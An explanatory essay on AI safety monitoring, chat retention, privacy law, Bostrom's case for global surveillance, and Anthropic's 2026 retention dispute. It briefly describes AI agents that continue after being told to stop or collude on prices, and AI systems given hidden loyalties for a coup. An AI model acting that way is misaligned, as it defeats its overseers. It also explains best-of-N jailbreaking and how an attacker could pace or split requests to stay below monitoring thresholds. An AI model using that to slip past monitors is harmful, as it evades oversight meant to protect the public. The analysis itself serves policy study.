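# Safety monitoring of AI, surveillance and privacy: the arguments and the law

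## What safety monitoring of AI involves and why it is disputed

Safety monitoring of AI means checking the use or behaviour of AI systems for misuse, danger to people or unintended actions. Chatbot companies do much of it themselves. OpenAI monitors ChatGPT, Anthropic monitors Claude and Google monitors Gemini, using software that scans conversations and staff who read some of them. Governments write the laws, receive reports from the companies and sometimes run their own surveillance. People confide medical worries, business plans and family quarrels to chatbots, so a search for the few dangerous users also examines the private affairs of everyone else. Supporters think this intrusion is justified because monitoring can prevent attacks and accidents. Critics doubt that operators will keep using it only for that purpose.

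### Conversations, agents and the companies behind them

The most familiar kind of monitoring is of conversations between users and chatbots. The company that runs the model, known as the provider, looks for people who want help with an attack, a fraud or some other prohibited act. To do this, it examines users' own words, which they often wrote believing that nobody else would read them.

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by operating tools such as a web browser or a payment service. The provider has to monitor what the agent does as well as what the user asks for, because an agent can go wrong even when the user has no bad intent. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a system that carries on after the user has told it to stop. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) describes three tools for monitoring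 agents. An identifier attached to an agent's output lets a bank, for example, know that it is dealing with software and trace that software to a user. Real-time monitoring can pause a suspicious action until the user confirms it, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. Activity logs let investigators reconstruct an accident afterwards. Some faults are visible only across a group of agents. If many agents' prices move together, for example, the agents may be colluding, even though a price rise by any one of them would be unremarkable.

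*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents are in one way easier to monitor than people, since developers can design them to record their own work automatically. It adds that agents also operate too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring to work. Monitoring agents still raises privacy problems. Chan and colleagues observe that if agents take over a wide range of human activities, information about an agent may amount to information about its user, and all of it passes through one company.

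Other checks examine developers rather than users. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, identifies twelve companies with published policies on how they handle severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework. These checks need test results and security procedures but not users' chats.

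Monitoring can also cover computing power, because the owners of large data centres can see who rents a great deal of it. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the use. When someone runs a large operation with such a model, the data centre's owner may be the only company able to notice.

### The path of a message

When someone with an ordinary ChatGPT account types a question about explosives, the message is linked to a known account before any safety check begins. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* lists the other information the company holds, including the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and any payment information, the internet address and time of the request, and the device's type and general location.

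A safety classifier then processes the message. This automated program scores prompts (what the user sends) and outputs (what the model replies) for signs of prohibited or dangerous use. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists other tools used alongside classifiers, including blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. The programs analyse behaviour as well as content, because messages that look harmless individually can form a worrying pattern across one or more conversations. At this stage the company has the message and the results of the automated checks, but no employee has necessarily seen either.

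If the classifier finds signs of a violation, it raises a flag, which signals that the conversation or account may need action or review. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that the typical result is a warning to the user or a blocked reply, and that OpenAI reserves bans for egregious behaviour.

The company behind a consumer chatbot stores conversations whether or not they are flagged, because users expect to find their old chats again. Monitoring therefore relies largely on records that the company would keep anyway, but a flag changes how long they are kept. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a limit of two years for the prompts and outputs of flagged chats and seven years for the classifier's scores. Anthropic can therefore keep a score for five years after deleting the conversation that would allow anyone to check it.

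The next step may be human review, in which someone employed by the provider or its customer reads the flagged material. Reviewers at OpenAI see the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it for closer investigation or find a violation. Anthropic's employees cannot open a consumer's conversations by default. The exceptions are chats that the user shares as feedback and chats that designated members of the Trust & Safety team need to see to enforce the company's rules.

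Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers, some of whom work for outside firms, read a subset of chats to improve the product as well as to enforce the rules. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to those firms. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of developers' privacy policies, asks what else, if anything, developers do to remove identifying information. The question is fair because people write their names, employers and diagnoses in the chats themselves.

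A company may ban a user it finds has broken its rules. OpenAI then disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to block new ones, and the user may appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals in that period and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. The total number of bans covers breaches of any of the company's terms, including use from a country where it does not offer its service, so it does not measure how many dangerous people the monitoring found.

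In a small number of cases the provider makes a police referral, meaning it chooses to give the police information about a user without being ordered to. OpenAI's stated test is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The police then hold the material too, and the company's rules on access and deletion do not bind them.

### How long providers keep chats

A retention period is how long a provider keeps prompts and outputs before deleting them. The consumer figures below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and from the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google policies already described. The figures for business customers come from OpenAI's guide for software developers and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Many businesses use the models through an API, a connection that lets them build a model into their own software.

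| | Consumer accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary use | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | API safety logs: up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, longer retention | After a ban, no stated limit | API safety logs: where the law requires it or protection from harm makes it reasonably necessary |
| Anthropic, ordinary use | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | API: up to 30 days; saved chats: until deletion, then up to 30 days |
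| Anthropic, flagged material | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Google Gemini | 18 months by default; 72 hours with activity-saving off; up to 3 years for chats that a reviewer has read | Separate terms may apply |

Business customers get more control over how long ordinary chats are kept. ChatGPT Enterprise customers can set their own retention period of at least 90 days, and Anthropic's *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* sets a minimum of 30 days. Once Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat, though, business customers are in the same position as consumers. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account can also open the content in it, so both they and OpenAI can see an employee's chats.

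Companies keep some data for long periods to train models rather than to monitor safety. Consumers who let Anthropic train its models on their chats agree to storage for up to five years in de-identified form, longer than the company keeps the text of a flagged conversation. Privacy settings can also limit less than their names suggest. A Gemini user who turns off "Keep Activity" stops Google from training on future chats, unless the user sends feedback, but Google still holds those chats for 72 hours and may use human reviewers to protect the service and the public.

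### The case for monitoring and the two main objections

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model has to recognise a request as dangerous before it can refuse, and a patient attacker can disguise the request or try again. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Each variation looks like a single odd question until a classifier compares it with the others. Anthropic says state-sponsored espionage and data extortion also come to light only across many requests. Records also help investigators find the cause of an accident, and *Governing AI Agents* adds that without visibility nobody can judge whether the safeguards on agents work. These are strong reasons to examine more than one message at a time, but they are weaker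 support for any particular amount of monitoring, because much of the evidence comes from companies that run the monitoring and decide which of its successes to publish.

According to the dual-use argument, a monitoring system built for safety can equally serve repression, commercial gain or other purposes. A program that identifies people planning a bombing could be retrained on different examples to identify people planning a workers' strike.

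According to the concentration argument, monitoring gives lasting power to the few who operate it, because they can see others without being seen. Chan and colleagues apply this argument to computing power. They argue that because a handful of companies dominate that market, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

### Four separate choices

The strength of these objections depends on how the monitoring is designed. A provider can decide separately whether to scan, whether to store, who may look and who must be told, though people on both sides often argue as if these were a single choice.

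A provider can scan messages without storing them. Chan and colleagues contrast a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message on the spot, with a log of everyone's chats. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. OpenAI still runs automated checks on each request under such agreements. However, a filter that keeps no records catches only what is visible at that moment. It suits clear rules, such as a cap on usage or a ban on leaking certain data, but misses an attacker who tries hundreds of variations.

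Storage fills that gap and creates most of the privacy risk. Harm from an agent may appear long after the agent has stopped running, so logs kept for investigators may have to last even longer. Thieves can steal stored conversations, and courts can demand them. Storage also makes function creep more likely, which is the gradual use of data or a system for purposes other than its original one. Anthropic moved from scanning to storing in June 2026, when it made 30-day retention a condition of using its strongest models, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

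A provider can keep data without letting staff read it. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to keep encrypted logs for some business customers but excludes those logs from human review unless the law requires it. Where people do need access, Chan and colleagues distinguish between limiting the detail in each record and limiting the number of records a person may open. An analyst who studies trends may need only totals, and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person's data, can protect individuals even in those totals. An investigator with a named suspect needs identifiable records, but only that suspect's, and could be required to justify the request to an outside adjudicator. To safeguard the data it retains from its strongest models, Anthropic records every access in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

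Providers' duty to tell someone is strongest for child sexual abuse material, which United States law requires them to report. That duty overrides even zero data retention (ZDR), and OpenAI keeps suspect images for manual review. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Of these, 12,614 came from hash-matching, which recognises only images already on file.

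The companies keep more discretion in other policies. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert about acute distress, but OpenAI does not show them the conversations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" notify a user of an enforcement action and the reasons for it. Its European privacy policy also permits disclosure to authorities, in compliance with the law, when OpenAI determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. That is a much looser standard than the imminent and credible harm the company says it requires before calling the police.

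The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts all of these choices. Data minimisation requires that personal data be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Purpose limitation forbids a company to use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. Storage limitation forbids it to keep data that identify people for longer than the purpose requires. None of these principles sets a fixed number of days, so their effect on a safety log depends on what a provider can show is necessary for safety.

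## Nick Bostrom's case for worldwide surveillance and the objections to it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that protection against some technologies would require governments to watch everyone on Earth in real time, the most extreme view of how much monitoring safety could require. AI appears in his argument mainly as the tool for this surveillance. He does not conclude that governments should build such a system, and critics doubt that anyone could build one without making tyranny more likely.

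### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. A nuclear bomb, for example, needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. If physics had allowed people to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, no government could have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the ingredients.

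Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

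He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance is central to only one of them.

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example | Value of surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from household materials | High: police must stop every attempt |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by using destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Doubtful: it may worsen conflict between states |
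| 2b | Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Usually low: penalties can come afterwards |
| 0 | Well-meaning people trigger a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Low: nobody intends any harm |

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He rejects a halt to all technological development as unrealistic and disastrous in itself. He suggests that changing enough people's motives to halve the number of would-be destroyers might cut the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one willing attacker, a hundred or a hundred thousand, and Bostrom treats the number needed as about equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. Halving the number of attackers covers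 less than a third of one such range, so if the number needed could lie anywhere across three to six of them, most of the risk remains.

The remaining options are policing and global governance, and some technologies would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country without adequate surveillance would endanger all the others. Bostrom would regard such a country as a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it refused to adopt it because its constitution protects privacy.

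### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "high-tech panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate. In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

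People may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers that such a system could have other uses.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption, not an estimate of what the equipment and staff would cost. Bostrom thinks that at that price, savings on ordinary crime might more than cover the expense.

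Bostrom gives no error rate, and the number of innocent people investigated depends on that rate. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is right 99% of the time, it catches most of the ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. At the same rate, a single check of eight billion people would produce about 80 million false alarms.

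A second check that is equally accurate and independent of the first would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Camera footage of someone assembling a weapon is also better evidence than software's inference of disloyalty from messages and movements. But every extra check that clears innocent people will also clear some attackers, and the system must catch almost all of them because a single successful attack could kill billions.

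### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes only that it gives a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. The more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger this reason becomes. He sets most of the objections aside as already well known and gives no overall verdict. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of the proposal, acknowledges that he argues "pro-tanto" and not "all things considered".

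Bostrom comes closest to a recommendation when he discusses timing. A blogger could publish a simple method of mass destruction tomorrow, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Governments might therefore need to build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. Futurism's *Big Brother* quotes him telling a TED audience that mass surveillance and global governance carry "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

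Bostrom gives two reasons why surveillance might still be worth the risk of totalitarianism. A system built carefully in calm times could prevent a worse one from being built in a panic, and so might even reduce that risk. If it did increase the risk, protection from mass destruction that is easy to cause might outweigh the increase.

### The dual-use argument

The dual-use argument against such a system has four premises.

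1. To catch rare attackers, a government has to watch almost everyone.
2. A system that can do this can also find and stop political opponents.
3. Whoever controls the system can switch it from one purpose to the other.
4. Over time, someone in control will want to.

If all four hold, a government that builds the system for safety is probably also building an instrument of repression.

Whether the government has to watch everyone depends on what the weapon requires. If a bomb could be made from glass and a battery, watching everyone who has the ingredients would mean watching the whole population. If the weapon needs a rare material or a specialised machine, the government can track that instead.

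Officials have reportedly already used a safety system against protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in 2022, during a banking scandal in China's Henan province, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to a protest by remotely turning their covid health codes red. The officials misused a system they already had and needed no new technology.

Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can pick out unknown dissidents from a whole population, but they accept that it can identify people whom the state already suspects. This weakens the safety case, because an imperfect system could be good enough for repression long before it was good enough to prevent catastrophes. A government trying to break up a protest movement often knows its leaders and can succeed even if it misses many of their followers. When it is trying to stop a home-made plague, it may have no suspect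 and must not miss anyone.

Good design can make a surveillance system harder to repurpose. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates and each decision-maker sees only the information that a legitimate purpose needs. That would obstruct a rogue official, but it would do much less against a government that appoints all the independent parties, because the cameras would already be in place. Bostrom also concedes that even a well-run system might inspire other governments to build copies without the safeguards.

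Even a small yearly risk of misuse becomes large if the system is permanent. If, for illustration, there is a 1% chance each year that control of the system passes to someone who wants to use it for repression, the chance over fifty years is about 40%. The argument is much weaker against a system that covers one kind of laboratory or that expires after an emergency.

### The concentration argument

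The concentration argument also has four premises.

1. The people who run the system can see everyone else, and nobody outside can see them.
2. They can therefore stop opponents before those opponents organise.
3. AI allows them to do so without the cooperation of many other people.
4. A group in this position could keep power for a very long time.

Supervision can reduce the secrecy, and Bostrom's officers work under observation. However, supervisors who answer to the same government give the public little protection. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would define humanity and decide how to protect it. They fear that a "global security elite" would pursue its own interests in humanity's name. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks they misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures become more intrusive only in proportion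 to the threat. This is a good answer only if someone other than the operators judges the size of the threat.

Surveillance does not always prevent opposition from organising. Anastasopoulos and Lian point to China in November 2022, when people in several cities protested against covid controls by holding up blank sheets of paper. They also point to Iran, where street cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026. They argue that the Iranian government survived through extreme violence, not technology. This is good evidence that cameras alone do not make a government secure. But the violence depended on people who were willing to shoot, and a future government might use machines instead.

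AI strengthens the concentration argument mainly by reducing the number of people a police state needs. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees in a country of about 16 million people. At that ratio, watching eight billion people would take 45 million officers. Any of them might refuse an order, or leak information as the contractor Edward Snowden did at the US National Security Agency in 2013. AI can now read messages and analyse video, so a small group could examine everyone's data with few witnesses. Replacing Bostrom's officers with AI would speed up the review of false alarms, but it would remove the people most likely to notice an abuse and object.

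*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to soldiers and officials, whose cooperation people have always needed to seize power. AI that can do their work could remove that need. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in AI systems that other people come to rely on. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

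None of these routes requires worldwide surveillance, although such surveillance would help the plotters find anyone who resisted. The paper recommends auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and sharing powerful AI more widely among independent institutions. Monitoring software needs these audits as much as any other AI, because a plotter who controlled it could keep it from flagging the plot.

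The most speculative part of the argument is how long such a group could rule. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, war, resistance and failed successions have typically brought down totalitarian states. Worldwide surveillance would make resistance harder, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Bostrom himself warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* uses what it calls a highly simplified calculation to put the chance of a lasting totalitarian regime below 1%. It also warns that totalitarian actors could capture institutions built to monitor other global dangers.

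### Comparing the two dangers

The comparison below uses invented numbers to show which quantities matter in the choice between catastrophe and tyranny. Bostrom gives no numbers for this choice.

Suppose surveillance prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have a 0.2% chance of happening each year, but creates a 0.1% chance each year of an entrenched tyranny. The catastrophe would kill 15% of humanity and each victim would lose 40 years of life, which averages 6 years per person across the whole population. The tyranny would last 30 years and make each year a fifth less worth living, which is also equivalent to losing 6 years per person.

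Each expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its yearly chance. Surveillance prevents an expected loss of 0.2% of 6 years, or 4.4 days per person each year. It causes an expected loss of 0.1% of 6 years, or 2.2 days. With these numbers surveillance is worth having, but modest changes to them reverse the result.

| Assumptions (all invented) | Days of life saved per person per year | Days of life lost per person per year |
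|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| The tyranny lasts 300 years | 4.4 | 22 |
| The tyranny lasts 300 years and the catastrophe kills everyone | 29 | 22 |
| Narrower controls already prevent half of the catastrophes | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Surveillance also makes ordinary life 1% worse for everyone | 4.4 | 5.8 |

How long the tyranny lasts has the largest effect. Someone who expects a dictatorship to collapse within a few decades can reasonably accept a risk that would be reckless if dictatorships lasted for centuries. The concentration argument therefore matters even if lasting tyranny is unlikely. The assumption that life under tyranny is only a fifth worse may also be too mild, since totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI*.

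The last row covers a cost that would arise even without a tyrant. Bostrom thinks people who believe they are always being recorded might become more guarded and conventional. If this made life 1% worse, the loss would outweigh the entire net benefit in the starting case. He also expects less crime and more trust between strangers, which might make ordinary life better instead. Whether everyday life became slightly better or slightly worse could decide the result, because surveillance would affect everyone every day, while the catastrophe would probably never happen.

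Nobody has reliable values for the two yearly chances. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, a small share of the population but far too many if each could destroy a city. The estimate of under 1% for lasting totalitarianism cannot simply replace the 0.1% in the example, because it is not a yearly figure and does not assume that a worldwide surveillance system exists.

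The risk of tyranny from a surveillance system should also be compared with the risk without one. If a frightened government would build a harsher system after the first attack, then part of that risk exists either way and should not count against a system built earlier.

Ćirković argues that surveillance could increase the danger it is supposed to prevent. In his view, totalitarianism radicalises people, so growing surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual and seem to justify still more surveillance. He names this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, but a novel is weak evidence about real terrorists. And if halving the number of attackers cuts the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling the number should add only about as much. The effect would matter most if the surveillance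 created many new enemies and still missed some of them. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the general danger that a remedy for a global threat may do more harm than good.

### Narrow monitoring, defence and mutual transparency

The strongest practical reply to worldwide surveillance is to monitor dangerous materials and equipment instead of people. Bostrom recommends starting this way. A few closely supervised companies could make DNA to order, so customers would not need their own synthesis machines. Suppliers could check who their customers are, and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms could vet their staff. Proposals to track AI chips apply the same idea. These measures affect far fewer people than making everyone wear a camera, and they reveal little about anyone's politics. They fail if a weapon of mass destruction can be made from ingredients that are already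 everywhere, which is the case that motivates Bostrom's argument. But nobody has shown that such a weapon is possible, whereas dangerous pathogens and the laboratories that handle them already exist.

Defensive technology reduces the harm an attacker can do, whoever the attacker is. Bostrom proposes "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, better air filters and earlier detection of outbreaks would help against both natural diseases and deliberate attacks. Ćirković would add a map of possible future technologies, so that researchers could recognise dangerous directions before reaching them. However, an attacker might use the map too, and some weapons may never have an adequate defence. The dual-use argument hardly applies to air filters, because they cannot be used to identify dissidents.

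Under mutual transparency, or "sousveillance", surveillance is widespread but the public can also watch the authorities. The engineer Steve Mann introduced the term, and David Brin defended a similar idea in *The Transparent Society* (1998). Mutual transparency counters the first premise of the concentration argument, because the people in charge can no longer hide. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal information does not produce equal power. A police officer who sees a citizen breaking the law can make an arrest, but a citizen who sees an officer do the same may only be able to complain. Full transparency would also expose unpopular people to their neighbours, so the threat to them could come from an intolerant majority instead of an intrusive government.

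Bostrom sketches a limited form of public involvement in which 100 randomly chosen citizens watch each suspicious feed without knowing whose it is. If at least ten of them think it deserves investigation, the authorities receive the feed and the person's identity. This would make it harder for officials to pursue a private grudge. But with 80 million false alarms per check, the panels would need eight billion viewings, or one for every person on Earth. Some viewers would also see a real attacker at work and might learn how to build the weapon.

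A more practical approach would let outsiders inspect the watchers' conduct while keeping everyone else's data private. The system could record every search in a log that its operators cannot alter, much as Anthropic records its reviewers' access to retained chats. Courts and opposition parties could then inspect the log without seeing the private data of the people under surveillance. This would make secret misuse harder while the courts still had the power to stop it, but it would not prevent a government from ignoring the courts.

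## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and the alternatives that followed

In June 2026 Anthropic made 30-day data retention a condition of using its strongest models, and some business customers with zero data retention (ZDR) refused to use them. By September both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced systems meant to catch slow-moving attacks while leaving the record of conversations under the customer's control. The dispute was over whether a provider can compare many conversations without storing them itself.

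### What the rule changed

The rule took effect on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it applies to Mythos-class models and to any later models of similar ability that the company designates. By December it covered six models, three named Claude Mythos and three named Claude Fable. A Fable model is a Mythos model with additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology.

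The rule changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic already stored their text. It removed an exception that customers with especially sensitive data had relied on. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, an organisation with zero data retention (ZDR) must turn on storage for a workspace (a separate area of its account) before using the models there. Otherwise, the API rejects requests to Fable 5 with an error. The organisation's other workspaces keep ZDR. Anthropic stores the text of customers who use its own platform, while the cloud company stores the text of customers who buy access through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

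Anthropic has loosened its description of the limits on this log since June. It originally told customers that employees could open a conversation only after a flag for "potential serious harm" or at the customer's written request. The current version drops the word "serious" and gives a flag as one example of what can lead to human review, so there may be others. It also drops an assurance that reviewers' software prevents them from copying or exporting what they read. The exception to the 30-day limit used to cover text in a safety investigation and now covers anything the automated systems have flagged. Reviewers may be working exactly as they did before, but Anthropic was able to widen its own permissions over a log it already held, which gives customers a reason to want the log kept elsewhere.

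### Why some attacks show only across many requests

Providers want a record of past requests because a single request can look innocent by itself. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Security engineers have good reasons to ask each of these questions, but one person who asks them in that order may be preparing a break-in.

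*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger operation that targeted about 50 organisations, drawn from a threat report Anthropic published in September. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, so a check of a single session could have missed most of the attack. Anthropic also wants to catch thieves who have taken over a customer's account. Their requests come from a legitimate login, so often only a comparison with the account's normal traffic would reveal them.

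The retention period affects which attacks monitoring software can detect. Suppose an attacker sends three harmless-looking requests a day for 20 days, and the software raises a flag once it finds 40 related requests in the record. If the provider deletes requests after 7 days, the record never holds more than 21 of them and the software misses the pattern. If the provider keeps them for 30 days, the software flags the pattern on day 14, six days before the attacker finishes.

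The provider could instead keep the 7-day record and lower the threshold to 20. That would catch the attacker even sooner, on day 7, but it would also flag an engineer who asks 20 related questions in one week and then moves on to other work.

| Record and threshold (invented) | Attacker sending 3 requests a day for 20 days | Engineer sending 20 requests in one week |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days, flag at 40 | Missed | No flag |
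| 7 days, flag at 20 | Caught on day 7 | False alarm |
| 30 days, flag at 40 | Caught on day 14 | No flag |

A longer record therefore helps the software distinguish a sustained campaign from a burst of ordinary work. In this example 14 days would be enough, but even 30 days would not stop a patient attacker who knew the rule. They could send 39 requests, wait 30 days for them to expire and then send the other 21. An attacker could also split the 60 requests evenly among three accounts. To count them together, the software would have to link the accounts, perhaps through a shared payment card or internet address, which would require more information about everyone.

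A system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record of it, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the firm Greyhound Research, points out in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. That record could be a short label on each request, such as "remote access tools", with the date and the account, rather than the full text. Sixty labels would be enough to trigger the rule in the example. Under its older ZDR agreements, Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers while discarding most of the text.

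Labels have two drawbacks. When researchers discover a new kind of attack, they cannot search old requests for it, because the labels cover only what the software was set to detect at the time. Also, nobody can tell from a label whether a flag was a mistake. Full text is most valuable for investigating flags, so a provider that leaves investigation to its customers has much less need to hold it.

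Cases like the 50-organisation operation are good evidence that such attacks happen, but they do not show how many attacks a 30-day record catches that checking each request on its own would miss.

### The objections and the retreat

A promise that few people would read the text did not satisfy banks and law firms. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, they must notify all their own customers and update contracts each time a new company holds their sensitive data. Strict rules also govern who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or non-public information, so even a careful and trustworthy reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to read them.

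According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from September, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests because running them would have exposed the questions.

In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI instead promised on 19 August to continue offering ZDR for its most capable models, and previewed a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. News that Anthropic was changing course leaked the next day, and on 1 September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Commercial pressure probably contributed to the change. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data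 Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* points out that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing for an expected stock-market listing.

From September until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR, although it had called retention "essential" for stopping attacks that span multiple requests in its August risk report. This exception is hard to reconcile with the view that every customer's traffic needs a 30-day record. It makes more sense if Anthropic considered these customers low-risk because it knew who they were and they had their own security teams. If so, the record matters most for customers the company knows little about.

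EFS reached public beta in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. EFS was available through Anthropic's platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's still to come. OpenAI had planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. It is unclear whether OpenAI did either, so the August preview is best read as a statement of what it intended to build.

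### How the replacements work

Both replacements can use a customer-held log, which keeps prompts and outputs in storage that the customer controls. The provider's automated systems may analyse this log. If a bank uses EFS, for example, its employees' requests and Claude's answers go to the bank's own cloud account, where the bank encrypts them with its own key. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

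Software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons. When it finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, an alert that contains neither prompts nor responses. The bank's security team can load the case into the software it already uses for other alerts and investigate.

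A customer that uses EFS may not have adopted all of these protections, because customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are each optional. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in its environment. Those customers have to trust Anthropic's design and also trust Amazon or Google to run the software properly.

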